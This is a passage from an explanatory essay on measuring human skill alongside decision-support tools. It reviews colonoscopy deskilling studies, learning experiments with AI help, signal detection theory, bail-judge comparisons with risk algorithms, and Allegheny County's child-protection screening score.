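| Used all along | People who always have it, and people who will lose it in month 5 |
| Just lost it | People who lose it in month 4 |

Wang and Baiocchi's estimate of the skilling effect uses only the first decision after someone loses the tool. Researchers could also follow the people who lost the tool earlier to see whether their skill comes back.

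The double wedge design needs many participants. Wang and Baiocchi simulated trials in which people agreed with a tool more often the more they used it. The double wedge estimated the overall benefit more accurately than randomising cases only when a trial had at least 175 decision-makers, or about 3,700 if past exposure had a weak effect. The median trial in their literature review had 89. But trials that randomise cases cannot measure the skilling effect without strong assumptions, so a small double wedge may still be worth running. Wang and Baiocchi also assume that the tool stays the same and gives a single recommendation, which excludes most chatbots. If colleagues discuss the tool, they can affect each other's decisions, and a hospital group might have to randomise whole sites.

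The review covered 274 trials of algorithmic advice in papers published between January 2023 and June 2026. Only 51 examined whether the effect changed with repeated use or lasted after the tool was removed. This count is probably not exact, because an AI research assistant made the first classification and one researcher corrected it. De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, also objects that most experiments last a single session, and that even longer ones tend to measure trust and reliance rather than whether people can still reason independently.

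Some evidence comes from a field experiment by Imai and colleagues (2023), which Wang and Baiocchi describe. A judge deciding whom to release before trial saw an algorithm's advice for a random selection of defendants. Imai and colleagues found no sign that advice in earlier cases affected later decisions, but they acknowledged that their test might have been too weak to detect an effect.

### Nineteen endoscopists in Poland

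The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspicious areas on the screen.

The usual measure of a doctor's performance at colonoscopy is the adenoma detection rate, the proportion of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter in the journal *Endoscopy*, suggests that this is probably because the rate reflects how carefully and completely a doctor inspects the bowel. Evaluators can therefore use it to measure skill without waiting years for cancers to appear. According to the letter, software may weaken this link, because it can raise the rate by pointing out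 tiny adenomas that are already in view, even if the doctor inspects no more carefully. The rate is therefore a better guide to skill when the software is off.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres. All had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years' experience. The centres installed detection software in late 2021 as part of a trial that switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared 1,443 unassisted colonoscopies from roughly three months before and three months after installation, excluding the first 100 examinations at each centre once the software was in place.

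| Centre | Detection rate before | Detection rate after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% |
| All | 28.4% (226 of 795) | 22.4% (145 of 648) |

The "after" figures for individual centres come from subtracting the study's counts. The overall fall was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms such as bleeding.

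Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. They also argue that deskilling may have made the software look better in earlier trials than it is. After the doctors began using the software, their detection rate was 25.3% with it and 22.4% without it, an apparent gain of 2.9 points, but their rate before they had the software was 28.4%.

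### Was it really a loss of skill?

Detection was also lower than before with the software on, though that difference could be due to chance. If the only change had been a loss of unassisted skill, we might expect the software to make up for much of it. Something else may therefore have reduced detection in examinations both with and without the software.

One possible explanation for the drop in detection is that the patients changed. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of people aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger people, so even small changes in who comes for a colonoscopy can affect the detection rate. The median age fell from 62 to 59, which would tend to lower detection, but the proportion of men, who have more adenomas, rose from 38.0% to 45.4%, which should have raised it. The researchers could adjust for age and sex, but they didn't know why 37% of the patients had been referred.

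Poland also suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, partway through the study. The centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the analysis rose from 795 before the software was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including assisted ones. If the doctors were busier, they may have hurried. Evaluators can normally check this from the withdrawal time, which is how long the doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on it. This seems to me the most serious gap, because hurrying would lower detection even if the doctors had lost no skill.

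Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that real skill loss is hard to reconcile with the lack of a significant fall in the study's secondary measures. This objection is weaker than it looks, because the average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell by about a fifth (from 0.54 to 0.43), as did the detection rate. The fall in the average was not significant because the average is a noisier measure. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), but these are so rare that the confidence interval includes changes of nearly half in either direction.

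Rates fell most at the centres where they had started highest. Budzyń and colleagues say this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That could explain why the rate fell more at centre 3 than at centre 2, but it doesn't easily explain why the average fell, since unusually low results should have risen in the same way. A more worrying possibility is that a few people account for most of the change. The rate for the five female endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, though chance could explain the difference between the two falls.

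The study's researchers, replying to letters about it, described their work as "hypothesis-generating" and called for trials to test whether the effect is real. Sánchez also treats the result as a signal from a single study with a weak design. That description is fair because the fall in detection is probably not just luck, but the study cannot show that the software caused it.

### Norway and Japan

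*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,013 colonoscopies that 13 Norwegian endoscopists performed before they had the AI software, while they used it, and after it was removed. Seven of them were inexperienced, with between 100 and 1,000 previous colonoscopies, and six had done more than 1,000. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, because the national registry records this without waiting for laboratory results.

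| | Before | With the software | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on. After its removal, neither group's detection rate differed significantly from its starting rate. After adjustment for patient differences, the inexperienced doctors' rate was almost the same at the end as at the beginning (odds ratio 1.03, where 1 means no change). Their unadjusted rate was higher at the end, but by then they were seeing older patients and fewer with inflammatory bowel disease, a group in whom they found fewer polyps.

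Pedersen and colleagues report neither deskilling nor lasting learning, but their confidence intervals include losses of up to about five percentage points in either group. A lasting loss as large as the one in the Polish study is just outside that range.

The trial had no group that never used the software, so it couldn't measure Wang and Baiocchi's skilling effect. For the inexperienced doctors, the last phase came on average about 17 months after the first. If they would normally have improved in that time, an unchanged rate could hide some harm. Their result also depends mostly on four people, who performed 420 of the 476 colonoscopies in the last phase. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

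Pedersen and colleagues suggest why their findings may differ from the Polish ones. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Doctors who are used to the software may pay less attention on days without it, but recover once it has gone for good. If so, the Polish doctors had changed their habits more than they had lost an ability. This is plausible, but the two studies also used different software and measures.

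A Japanese study is a better test of that idea, because its doctors also kept using the software. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) reports on a hospital that installed the software in half its endoscopy rooms. It matched 2,356 patients examined with the software to the same number examined without it over three years. Doctors whose detection rate was at least 25% at the start got better at finding adenomas without the software, while those with lower rates showed no significant change. Steady use therefore does not always reduce unaided skill, although three years of ordinary experience could have hidden a decline here too.

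The letter in *Endoscopy* points out that, in the same data, doctors found more large adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers in the group examined without the software. The letter suggests that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths. But an invasive cancer is usually harder to overlook than a tiny adenoma, so the difference may instead have arisen because sicker patients happened to be examined without the software. Either way, a stable detection rate is not enough to show that doctors are still finding the most serious growths.

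### Learning with the answer already there

These studies mostly concern people who already had the skill. Never-skilling, which means failing to develop the skill in the first place, needs separate evidence because someone who learned with a tool has no earlier unassisted performance to compare with.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised experiments with 1,222 members of the public. In the first, people solved 12 fraction problems, and one group had GPT-5 in a sidebar with the answers already loaded. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used the AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, compared with 74% and 11% for those who had worked alone.

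That comparison was not quite fair, because the researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and someone in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could pass this test by copying from the AI. They kept 185 of the 191 people in the AI group but only 120 of the 163 in the other. In a second experiment, they tested everyone on easy problems before introducing the AI and used those results to decide whom to exclude. The AI group then solved 71% of the final problems and the other group 77%, a gap of 6 percentage points, down from 17 in the first experiment. The difference in skipping was no longer significant. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, again found worse performance after AI use.

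How people used the AI seemed to matter.

| Group in the second experiment | Final problems solved | Final problems skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Had no AI | 77% | 7% |
| Had AI but reported not using it | 89% | 7% |
| Used it for hints or clarification | 76% | 5% |
| Used it mainly for direct answers | 65% | 13% |

The people who asked for hints may have been more able or more motivated from the start, so their results don't show that asking for hints protects skill. The people who ignored the AI probably did have such a head start, because they did much better than those who never had it, even though both groups had practised alone. The groups had similar scores on the initial test, but it had only three easy problems and could not reveal much.

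People don't forget how to add fractions in fifteen minutes. The AI group had less practice and may have been annoyed to lose the help, and nobody's pay depended on getting answers right. The experiments are therefore better evidence about practice and effort than about the loss of professional skill. Liu and colleagues cite a longer experiment, by Bastani and colleagues (2025), that is closer to the question. High-school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse on their own. A version of GPT-4 designed to tutor them reduced the harm but did not remove it.

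In *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) argue that people acquire a skill by attempting something, failing and revising, and that a tool which does this for learners may stop the skill from forming. Suppose two trainee doctors correctly decide that a patient should not have a blood thinner. The first missed an old stomach bleed in the chart, then found it on rereading after a supervisor objected. The second read the software's warning and so got no practice at finding the bleed.

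There is very little evidence on medical trainees. In a letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov (2025) worry that trainees will learn to look for the software's marks instead of polyps. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when the software was on. Budzyń and colleagues agree that the question is important and that evidence is scarce.

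Neither of the reassuring colonoscopy studies followed doctors who had the software from their first day. Pedersen and colleagues required doctors to have done at least 100 colonoscopies, and Okumura and colleagues excluded patients whom novices had examined. A direct test would randomly assign new trainees to learn with or without the software, then compare the two groups with it off. The test would have to start early, because trainees' detection rates rose after about 140 supervised colonoscopies in a study that Pedersen and colleagues cite.

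I know of no comparable test for call screeners. New screeners at the Allegheny office see a risk score from the start, so a supervisor who sees only their final decisions can't easily tell whether they could rank the same reports without the score.

### Tools that teach

A tool can also improve its users' skill by pointing out mistakes they can learn from. Margondai and colleagues note that two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills. They add that AI might be different because it can take over the reasoning as well as the arithmetic. De Jong cites a study of chess players in which some improved with AI feedback and others stagnated, depending on how they chose to use it.

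Such gains are easier to look for when a tool comments after the professional has made a decision. AI Consult, which clinicians use at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, works roughly this way, checking what they enter in a patient's record and alerting them to possible errors. An evaluator can count the errors clinicians make in each entry before they see an alert about it. If these errors become less common over several months, but not among colleagues without the tool, the clinicians have probably learned something.

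Clinicians who know a check is coming may write a careless first entry and wait to be corrected, so the count could understate their skill. They may also learn to write entries that don't trigger alerts, without treating patients any better. Independent reviewers, rather than the software that produces the alerts, should therefore judge the first entries.

### Testing people without the tool

Hospitals and public agencies don't have to wait for large trials. In another letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend auditing performance with and without AI as separate measures, and scheduling regular work or simulation with the AI off. They accept that doctors will practise some tasks less when software takes them over, and may use the time for something better. In their view this becomes unsafe if an organisation fails to preserve the skills that people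 need when the software is missing or wrong. (How much those skills are worth if the tool is very reliable is a separate question.)

Different tests would detect different problems.

| Test | What a poor result would suggest | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases with the tool off | People do worse in normal working conditions, through lost skill or lost attention | It takes many cases, and patients may lose the tool's benefit |
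| Simulated cases with the tool off | People cannot do the task well even when they are trying | They know that it is a test |
| A judgement recorded before the advice appears | People's own first judgements are getting worse | They know that advice is coming |
| A simulated failure of the tool | People do not notice the failure, work out what is wrong or take over in time | It may not resemble a real failure |

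Reviewing ordinary cases done with the tool off comes closest to what Budzyń and colleagues studied. This method suits a department better than an individual because it needs many cases. To detect a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4% with the usual statistical settings, an evaluator would need about 820 colonoscopies from before the tool was introduced and 820 done without it afterwards. The 19 Polish endoscopists in the study averaged only 42 and 34 each. The evaluator should also record withdrawal times and reasons for referral, and include colleagues who have never used the software, if there are any.

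Simulation needs fewer cases because everyone can see the same ones, including rare and difficult ones, which removes the problem of changing patients. Simulation measures what people can do, whereas ordinary work also shows whether they do it. Using both would help explain a result like the Polish one. Doctors who did badly without the software on ordinary days but well in simulation would probably need help with attention or workload, while those who did badly in both would need retraining.

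Pilots are the usual comparison, but writers on AI draw different lessons from them. Budzyń and colleagues say in their reply that too much automation has weakened pilots' manual flying. Margondai and colleagues cite research by Casner and colleagues (2014), which found that pilots' manual skills were largely intact but that they had become worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing a failure and deciding what to do next. A hospital that tested only whether doctors could still handle the equipment might miss a similar loss. A better test would simulate a wrong recommendation or a screen that stops marking polyps halfway through, and record how long the doctor takes to notice.

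A child-protection office could test at little risk whether its screeners keep their skill. For a random sample of reports, the software would hide the score until the screener had written a provisional decision and the reasons for it. The screener would then see the score and could change the decision, so no child or family would lose whatever protection the tool provides. Reviewers who had not seen the score could judge the provisional decisions, and the office could compare the results over time and between screeners hired before and after the tool was introduced.

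The test should also remove any other help that came with the tool. Some software prompts users to state their own view or consider an alternative before accepting its advice. De Jong warns that people may come to depend on these prompts too, and stop questioning their own judgement without a reminder. A screener who does well with the score hidden but the prompts still on the screen may do worse when both are gone.

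Regular practice without the tool could itself prevent deskilling. A department that switches its software off every Friday and finds no decline in skill has learned that its routine works, but doctors who use the software every day might still lose skill.

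## How can skill be measured when many outcomes are never seen?

An evaluator has to know the right answers to score a test of skill. In a simulation, the evaluator can choose cases with known answers, but in ordinary work many of the answers never become known. For example, soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether to release the defendant on bail until trial. Court records show whether a released defendant fails to return, but nobody learns whether a detained defendant would have come back.

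The selective labels problem, in which many outcomes are never seen, can make a good tool look bad. Suppose a tool gives 100 defendants a high risk score. The judge releases 40 of them because each has a relative in court who promises to bring them back, and detains the other 60. Eight of the 40 fail to return. Half of the 60 would also have failed to return if released, but no one observes that. The failure rate would have been 38% if all 100 had been released, but the recorded rate is 20%, so an evaluator who relied on the records would conclude that the tool exaggerates the risk.

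Court records can mislead about judges too, because a judge can usually lower the failure rate among released defendants by releasing fewer people.

### Skill and strictness

A judge deciding on bail and a radiologist reading X-rays both rank cases by how worrying they look, then act on those above a threshold. Skill is how well the ranking separates real cases from harmless ones. Strictness is how low the threshold is; a stricter person detains or diagnoses more readily.

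Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, measures skill separately from strictness. It needs a hit rate, the share of real cases that the person catches, and a false-alarm rate, the share of harmless cases that the person wrongly flags. The skill index is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(20%) is −0.84. Someone who flags real and harmless cases equally often has a d′ of zero.

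Suppose three radiologists read the same X-rays, and later tests reveal which patients were ill.

| Reader | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% | 1.68 |
| B | 90% | 34% | 1.69 |
| C | 90% | 20% | 2.12 |

Reader B catches more illness than reader A but has about the same skill. B has a lower threshold for diagnosis, and A could get the same results by diagnosing more readily. Reader C is more skilled than A, catching as much illness as B with no more false alarms than A. A tool that makes A perform like B has lowered A's threshold, while one that makes A perform like C has helped A tell sick patients from healthy ones.

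Greater strictness may still be worthwhile. If 300 of 1,000 patients are ill, B misses 30 of them and A misses 60, but B wrongly diagnoses 238 healthy patients and A only 140. B's threshold is better if missing an illness is at least 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm.

Suppose two judges have those same rates, and each decides whether to release 1,000 defendants, 300 of whom would fail to return if released. Judge A releases 620 people, and 9.7% of them fail to return. Judge B releases 492, and 6.1% fail to return. Judge B looks much better on the court's records, although the two are equally skilled. The court could see this from d′, but can't calculate it because both rates depend on what the detained defendants would have done.

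The formula also assumes that a person's impressions of real and harmless cases follow bell curves of equal width. If they don't, d′ can change even when only the threshold has moved.

*Clinical application of chest CT image screening combined with nanopore targeted sequencing* gives real figures for radiologists looking for tuberculosis. A reader with 22 years' experience missed 16% of cases, and one with eight years' experience missed 27%. But the more experienced reader raised false alarms for 37% of the other patients, compared with 18%. These figures give a d′ of 1.31 for the more experienced reader and 1.54 for the other, so the lower miss rate probably came from a lower threshold. (Only 55 patients had tuberculosis, and chance could explain the difference in d′.)

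There is evidence that a tool's recommendations can change how strict its users are. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40%. Albright argues that recommendations change how much judges stand to lose from certain decisions. A judge may, for instance, find it easier to defend a release that the software had recommended.

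### Radiologists who diagnose more and miss more

Pneumonia treatment creates selective labels because once a patient has taken antibiotics, it is often impossible to tell whether they ever had the disease. In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021) compared radiologists despite this problem, using 5.5 million chest X-rays from emergency departments run by the US Veterans Health Administration. For each radiologist, they calculated a diagnosis rate and a miss rate, which is the share of all patients who left without a diagnosis and came back with pneumonia within ten days.

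The method depends on how patients reach radiologists. Who reads an X-ray depends largely on who is available when the patient arrives, so radiologists working at the same place and time see similar patients. Economists call this quasi-random assignment, because nobody draws lots but the effect is much the same. About the same share of each radiologist's patients must then have pneumonia, and we can compare two radiologists without knowing what that share is. Here are four invented ones:

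| Radiologist | Diagnosis rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9% | 0.5% |
| B | 12% | 1.0% |
| C | 8% | 2.0% |
| D | 8% | 1.2% |

B's miss rate is half a percentage point higher than A's, so B must have caught half a point fewer real cases. B also diagnosed three points more patients, so B must have raised 3.5 points more false alarms. A different threshold can't explain doing worse on both counts, so B is less skilled than A. C is also less skilled than A, because C caught 1.5 points fewer real cases but made only one point fewer diagnoses, and so raised half a point more false alarms. D missed more cases than A but raised fewer false alarms, which a higher threshold could explain.

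Chan and colleagues found that radiologists with higher diagnosis rates also had higher miss rates. If radiologists differed only in their thresholds for diagnosis, those who diagnosed more patients would miss fewer cases. Even among radiologists with the same diagnosis rate, the miss rate at the 90th percentile was 0.7 percentage points higher than at the 10th.

To estimate how much skill matters, the researchers fitted a model in which each radiologist sees an imperfect signal of the patient's condition and diagnoses everyone above a threshold. In this model, differences in skill explain 39% of the variation in radiologists' decisions and 78% of the variation in outcomes. These percentages depend on the model being roughly right, whereas the ranking rule requires only that radiologists see similar patients and that misses are counted reliably. The count leaves out missed patients who recovered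 at home without coming back. The radiologists' patients were also not perfectly matched, but the main results held at the hospitals where they were matched most closely.

The model also suggests that a radiologist's strictness depends on skill as well as preference. The average radiologist treated a missed case as 6.7 times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis. A radiologist with that view who finds X-rays hard to read should diagnose more patients to be safe. Making all radiologists diagnose at the same rate could therefore harm patients, while training the less skilled ones would help.

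The more skilled radiologists tended to write shorter reports but spend longer on them, so a marking scheme that rewarded length would probably have ranked the less skilled radiologists higher.

A hospital could use the same rule to test an AI tool, although this study didn't involve AI. It could give the tool to randomly chosen radiologists and compare them with the rest. If the radiologists with the tool diagnosed fewer patients and missed fewer cases, they would have become more skilled. If their diagnoses rose by more than their misses fell, they might only have lowered their threshold for diagnosis.

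### Judges who override a risk score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) used quasi-random assignment to compare bail judges with an algorithm. In the city studied, software scores each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and on the risk of a new arrest. It recommends detention for anyone with the highest new-arrest score. The study covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges, who worked in shifts and so saw similar defendants. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

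Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed so that a judge's strictness would not affect the comparison with the algorithm. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated what would have happened if the court had instead released the 80% whom the algorithm scored lowest. A judge who agreed with the algorithm's ranking but wanted to release more or fewer people would do exactly as well as the algorithm, so a judge who did worse must have released the wrong people.

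Judges had detained some of the people whom the algorithm would have released, so no one could observe how those people would have behaved if released. To estimate this, the researchers took everyone with a score below some cut-off. For each judge, they plotted the share of this group that the judge released against the rate of misconduct (missing court or a new arrest) among those released. A judge who releases nearly everyone leaves almost no outcomes hidden, so the researchers extended the trend across judges to a release rate of 100% to estimate the misconduct rate for the whole group. They repeated this with other cut-offs to cover the range of judges' release rates.

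Without this step, the data would show only that between 0% and 98% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. The low figure assumes that every detained defendant would have misbehaved if released, and the high figure assumes that every one would have behaved well.

The researchers estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. On average, the judges' choices raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. About 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. Among the defendants judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, but the estimated rate for all defendants was 14.7%. So judges as a group seem to have detained people who were slightly safer than those they released.

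The estimate that 10% of judges beat the algorithm has a standard error of about six percentage points, so the true share could be close to zero or above 20%. But luck doesn't explain all the differences between judges, because those who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too. The better judges didn't override the algorithm significantly more or less often than the others, which is another reason not to evaluate people by their override rates.

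The comparison is fair only if judges are trying to do what the algorithm does. The law in this city allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, and the results barely changed when the researchers gave more weight to more serious kinds of misconduct. A child-protection worker who overrides a score, however, may have several legitimate aims. A new arrest is also an imperfect measure of crime, since police do not arrest everyone who commits one.

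These judges had seen the score before they decided, so the study did not measure their unassisted skill. They may have done worse than the algorithm but better than they would have without its score.

Judges also use the same tool differently under pressure. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) reports that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed, so an evaluator who took closer agreement with the tool as a sign of better judgement would have been wrong.

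### The same court with and without a score

To find out what a score adds, researchers need similar cases in which the judge does not see it. The experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, mentioned earlier, provides them (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*). Court staff calculated a Public Safety Assessment for every defendant from age and criminal history, but gave it to the judge only when the case number ended in an even digit. The assessment recommends either a signature bond, which releases the defendant on a promise to return, or cash bail, which requires a deposit. The analysis covers the first case in the study for each of 1,891 people.

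Imai and colleagues divide defendants into three kinds. "Safe" defendants would behave well whatever the judge decided, "risky" ones would misbehave whatever the judge decided, and "preventable" ones would misbehave only if released. A useful score should make judges more lenient with safe defendants and stricter with preventable ones. Nobody can see which kind a defendant is, so the method needs four assumptions:

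- Chance decided which cases came with a score.
- The score affected defendants only through the judge's decision.
- A stricter decision never makes misconduct more likely.
- The researchers' data include everything that influenced both the judge's decision and the defendant's behaviour.

The last assumption is doubtful because lawyers sometimes told the judge about a defendant's job or family. The researchers therefore developed a way to check how much such missing information would matter. They found that the score had little overall effect, though there were some hints that it made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with risky men.

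*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) avoids the last two assumptions by using a simpler measure. It counts two kinds of error: a signature bond for someone who then misbehaves, and "needless bail", meaning cash bail for someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond. The measure does not consider whether cash bail would have prevented any misconduct.

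Nobody can count needless bail directly, but the experiment can show whether the score changed it. Because chance decided who saw a score, about the same share of defendants in each group would have come back to court on a signature bond. Some of them received one and did come back, and the rest received cash bail. If the visible part is smaller in one group, the hidden part must be larger by the same amount. The counts in the earlier paper show how this works for missed court dates:

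| | Judge alone (943 cases) | Judge with score (948 cases) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, missed court | 218 (23.1%) | 221 (23.3%) | +0.2 points |
| Signature bond, came back | 487 (51.6%) | 484 (51.1%) | −0.6 points |
| Needless bail | Unknown | Unknown | +0.6 points |

The score therefore appears to have raised total errors by 0.8 percentage points, but the margin of error on these raw counts is about seven points either way. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who adjusted for defendants' characteristics, found no significant difference for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes, though a modest benefit or harm could have gone undetected.

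The judge's decisions matched the score's recommendation in 75.5% of cases when the judge saw the score and 69.9% when the judge did not. But the judge gave signature bonds to almost exactly the same share of defendants in both groups. In this court, the score seems to have changed some individual decisions without making the judge noticeably stricter, more lenient or more accurate.

No defendant had a bail decision made by the score alone, so researchers can only estimate a range for how it would have done. In 943 cases, the judge did not see the score. In 195 of these, the judge gave a signature bond when the score recommended cash bail, and the outcome is known. In another 89, the judge set cash bail when the score recommended a signature bond, so the outcome under a signature bond is hidden. Researchers can calculate the best and worst results that the hidden outcomes allow, then narrow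 the range using the other half of the experiment, where judges saw the score.

Even allowing for this uncertainty, following the score alone would have led to more needless bail than the judge's decisions did. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that, for missed court dates, the judge was the better choice if needless bail was considered at least 1.63 times as bad as a failed release. For violent crime, the threshold was 0.35 times. Below those thresholds, neither the judge nor the score alone was clearly better. Llama 3, a now outdated language model, was also harsher than the judge.

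These results seem to contradict those of Angelova and colleagues, whose algorithm beat most judges. This may be partly because the Dane County score was stricter than the judge, recommending cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in about 25%. Angelova and colleagues would have adjusted the algorithm to match the judge's rate before comparing the two. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendations without this adjustment. That is the right test for a court considering whether to follow them, but it doesn't show whether the score ranks defendants worse than the judge does. The two studies also covered different courts, tools and judges.

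The Dane County analyses use about 40% of the cases in the experiment, and the researchers call their results an illustration of the method. Neither analysis accounts for the effects of repeated use that Wang and Baiocchi warn about. Still, the small effect is consistent with the wider evidence. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

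### The reasons behind the choices

These methods can show that one professional distinguishes cases better than another, but they cannot show why either made their decisions. A judge who copied every recommendation from Angelova and colleagues' algorithm would perform exactly as well as the algorithm, and so better than most of the judges in the study. A judge who reached the same decisions by reading every file closely would get the same score.

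High diagnosis rates are just as ambiguous. In *Pneumonia diagnosis performance in the emergency department*, a clinician told interviewers that doctors often "treat a lot of things empirically to cover in case it is pneumonia". The diagnosis rate would be the same whether such a doctor was being cautious for the patient's sake, was unsure how to read the signs, or was short of time to find out more.

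Angelova and colleagues examined patterns in judges' decisions to explain why some judges did better than others. The better judges outperformed a model that predicted their own decisions from the information the algorithm used, which suggests that they made good use of other information, such as the notes in a defendant's file. The weaker judges did worse than the model of their own decisions. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race, while the better judges put more on mental health, drug use and money.

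This evidence is useful for training, but it describes groups of judges. It cannot show whether a particular judge detained a defendant because of a worrying note in the file or because of a violent case the week before. To investigate that, a court would need to record the judge's reasons at the time. It could then compare the reasons for releases that went well with the reasons for those that went badly. For detained defendants, the court would have the judge's reasons but still not know whether the decision was right.

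## What counts as good judgement when there is no agreed right answer?

In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the law let bail judges consider only the risk of misconduct, so the researchers could define a correct decision even when they could not observe one. Diagnosis is similar, since a patient either has a blood clot or does not. Child-protection screeners have no such standard, because their agency aims to protect children, leave harmless families alone, obey the law and treat racial groups fairly, all with too few investigators to visit everyone. The tool predicts something related to these aims but different from all of them.

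### From a score to a decision

*Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024), a county summary, explains that staff in Allegheny County must investigate every report in the more serious legal category, which includes bodily injury and sexual abuse. They can choose whether to investigate other reports, such as those of neglect, truancy and drug use by parents, so the tool's score can affect the decision only on these. Even then, the screener has several questions to settle, and the score helps with only some of them.

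| What the screener has to settle | What the score contributes |
|---|---|
| Whether the law requires an investigation | Nothing, since this depends on the allegation |
| Whether the child is in danger today | An indirect clue from records about the family |
| Whether a court is likely to remove the child within two years | A direct estimate |
| Whether an investigation would make the child safer | Very little |
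| How much intrusion on families is acceptable | Nothing |

The fourth question is easy to confuse with the third. Suppose one child has a high score, but an investigator visited the family last month, and another visit would lower the risk of serious harm only from 20% to 19%. A second child has a low score, and a visit would lower the risk from 6% to 2%. A county that wants to prevent harm should visit the second family first, although the first child is in more danger.

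*Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a study of a similar tool in Colorado, describes other cases where following the score would be a mistake. State law requires an investigation when a caller clearly alleges sexual abuse, even if the child has a low score and no history of contact with the agency. If a new complaint falls short of the legal definition of abuse or neglect, the agency should not investigate, even if the child has a long history and a high score.

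Screeners in Allegheny County told researchers that they focused on immediate safety and were unsure how to combine it with a prediction about the next two years. Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI*, point out that grading screeners against the tool's own target assumes they should learn to act like the tool. That assumption would be reasonable for a radiologist looking for pneumonia, but for a screener it presupposes answers to most of the questions in the table.

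### When the tool showed the wrong number

If a screener may have good reasons to depart from an accurate score, an evaluator needs some other way to recognise a good override. A software fault in Allegheny County made one possible. Some database queries returned zeros for facts in the county's records, so screeners saw scores that were too low or too high. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what the screeners had seen and done. Their data covered 11,802 referrals in which screeners had a choice.

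At the time, the tool marked the highest-risk referrals as "mandatory" investigations, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss one.

| What the screen showed | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| "Mandatory" (all such referrals) | 66% |
| "Mandatory", when the recalculated score did not justify the label | 57% |
| A score of 11 to 15, when the recalculated score was higher | Almost 60% |
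| A score of 11 to 15 (other referrals) | About 30% |

Screeners were less likely to follow scores that a fault had made wrong. They did especially well when the score was too low. Referrals that should have been labelled "mandatory" were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score was displayed. Investigators' later decisions also supported the screeners' judgement. Among investigated referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county offered services in more than half of those whose score was too low and in 15% of the others.

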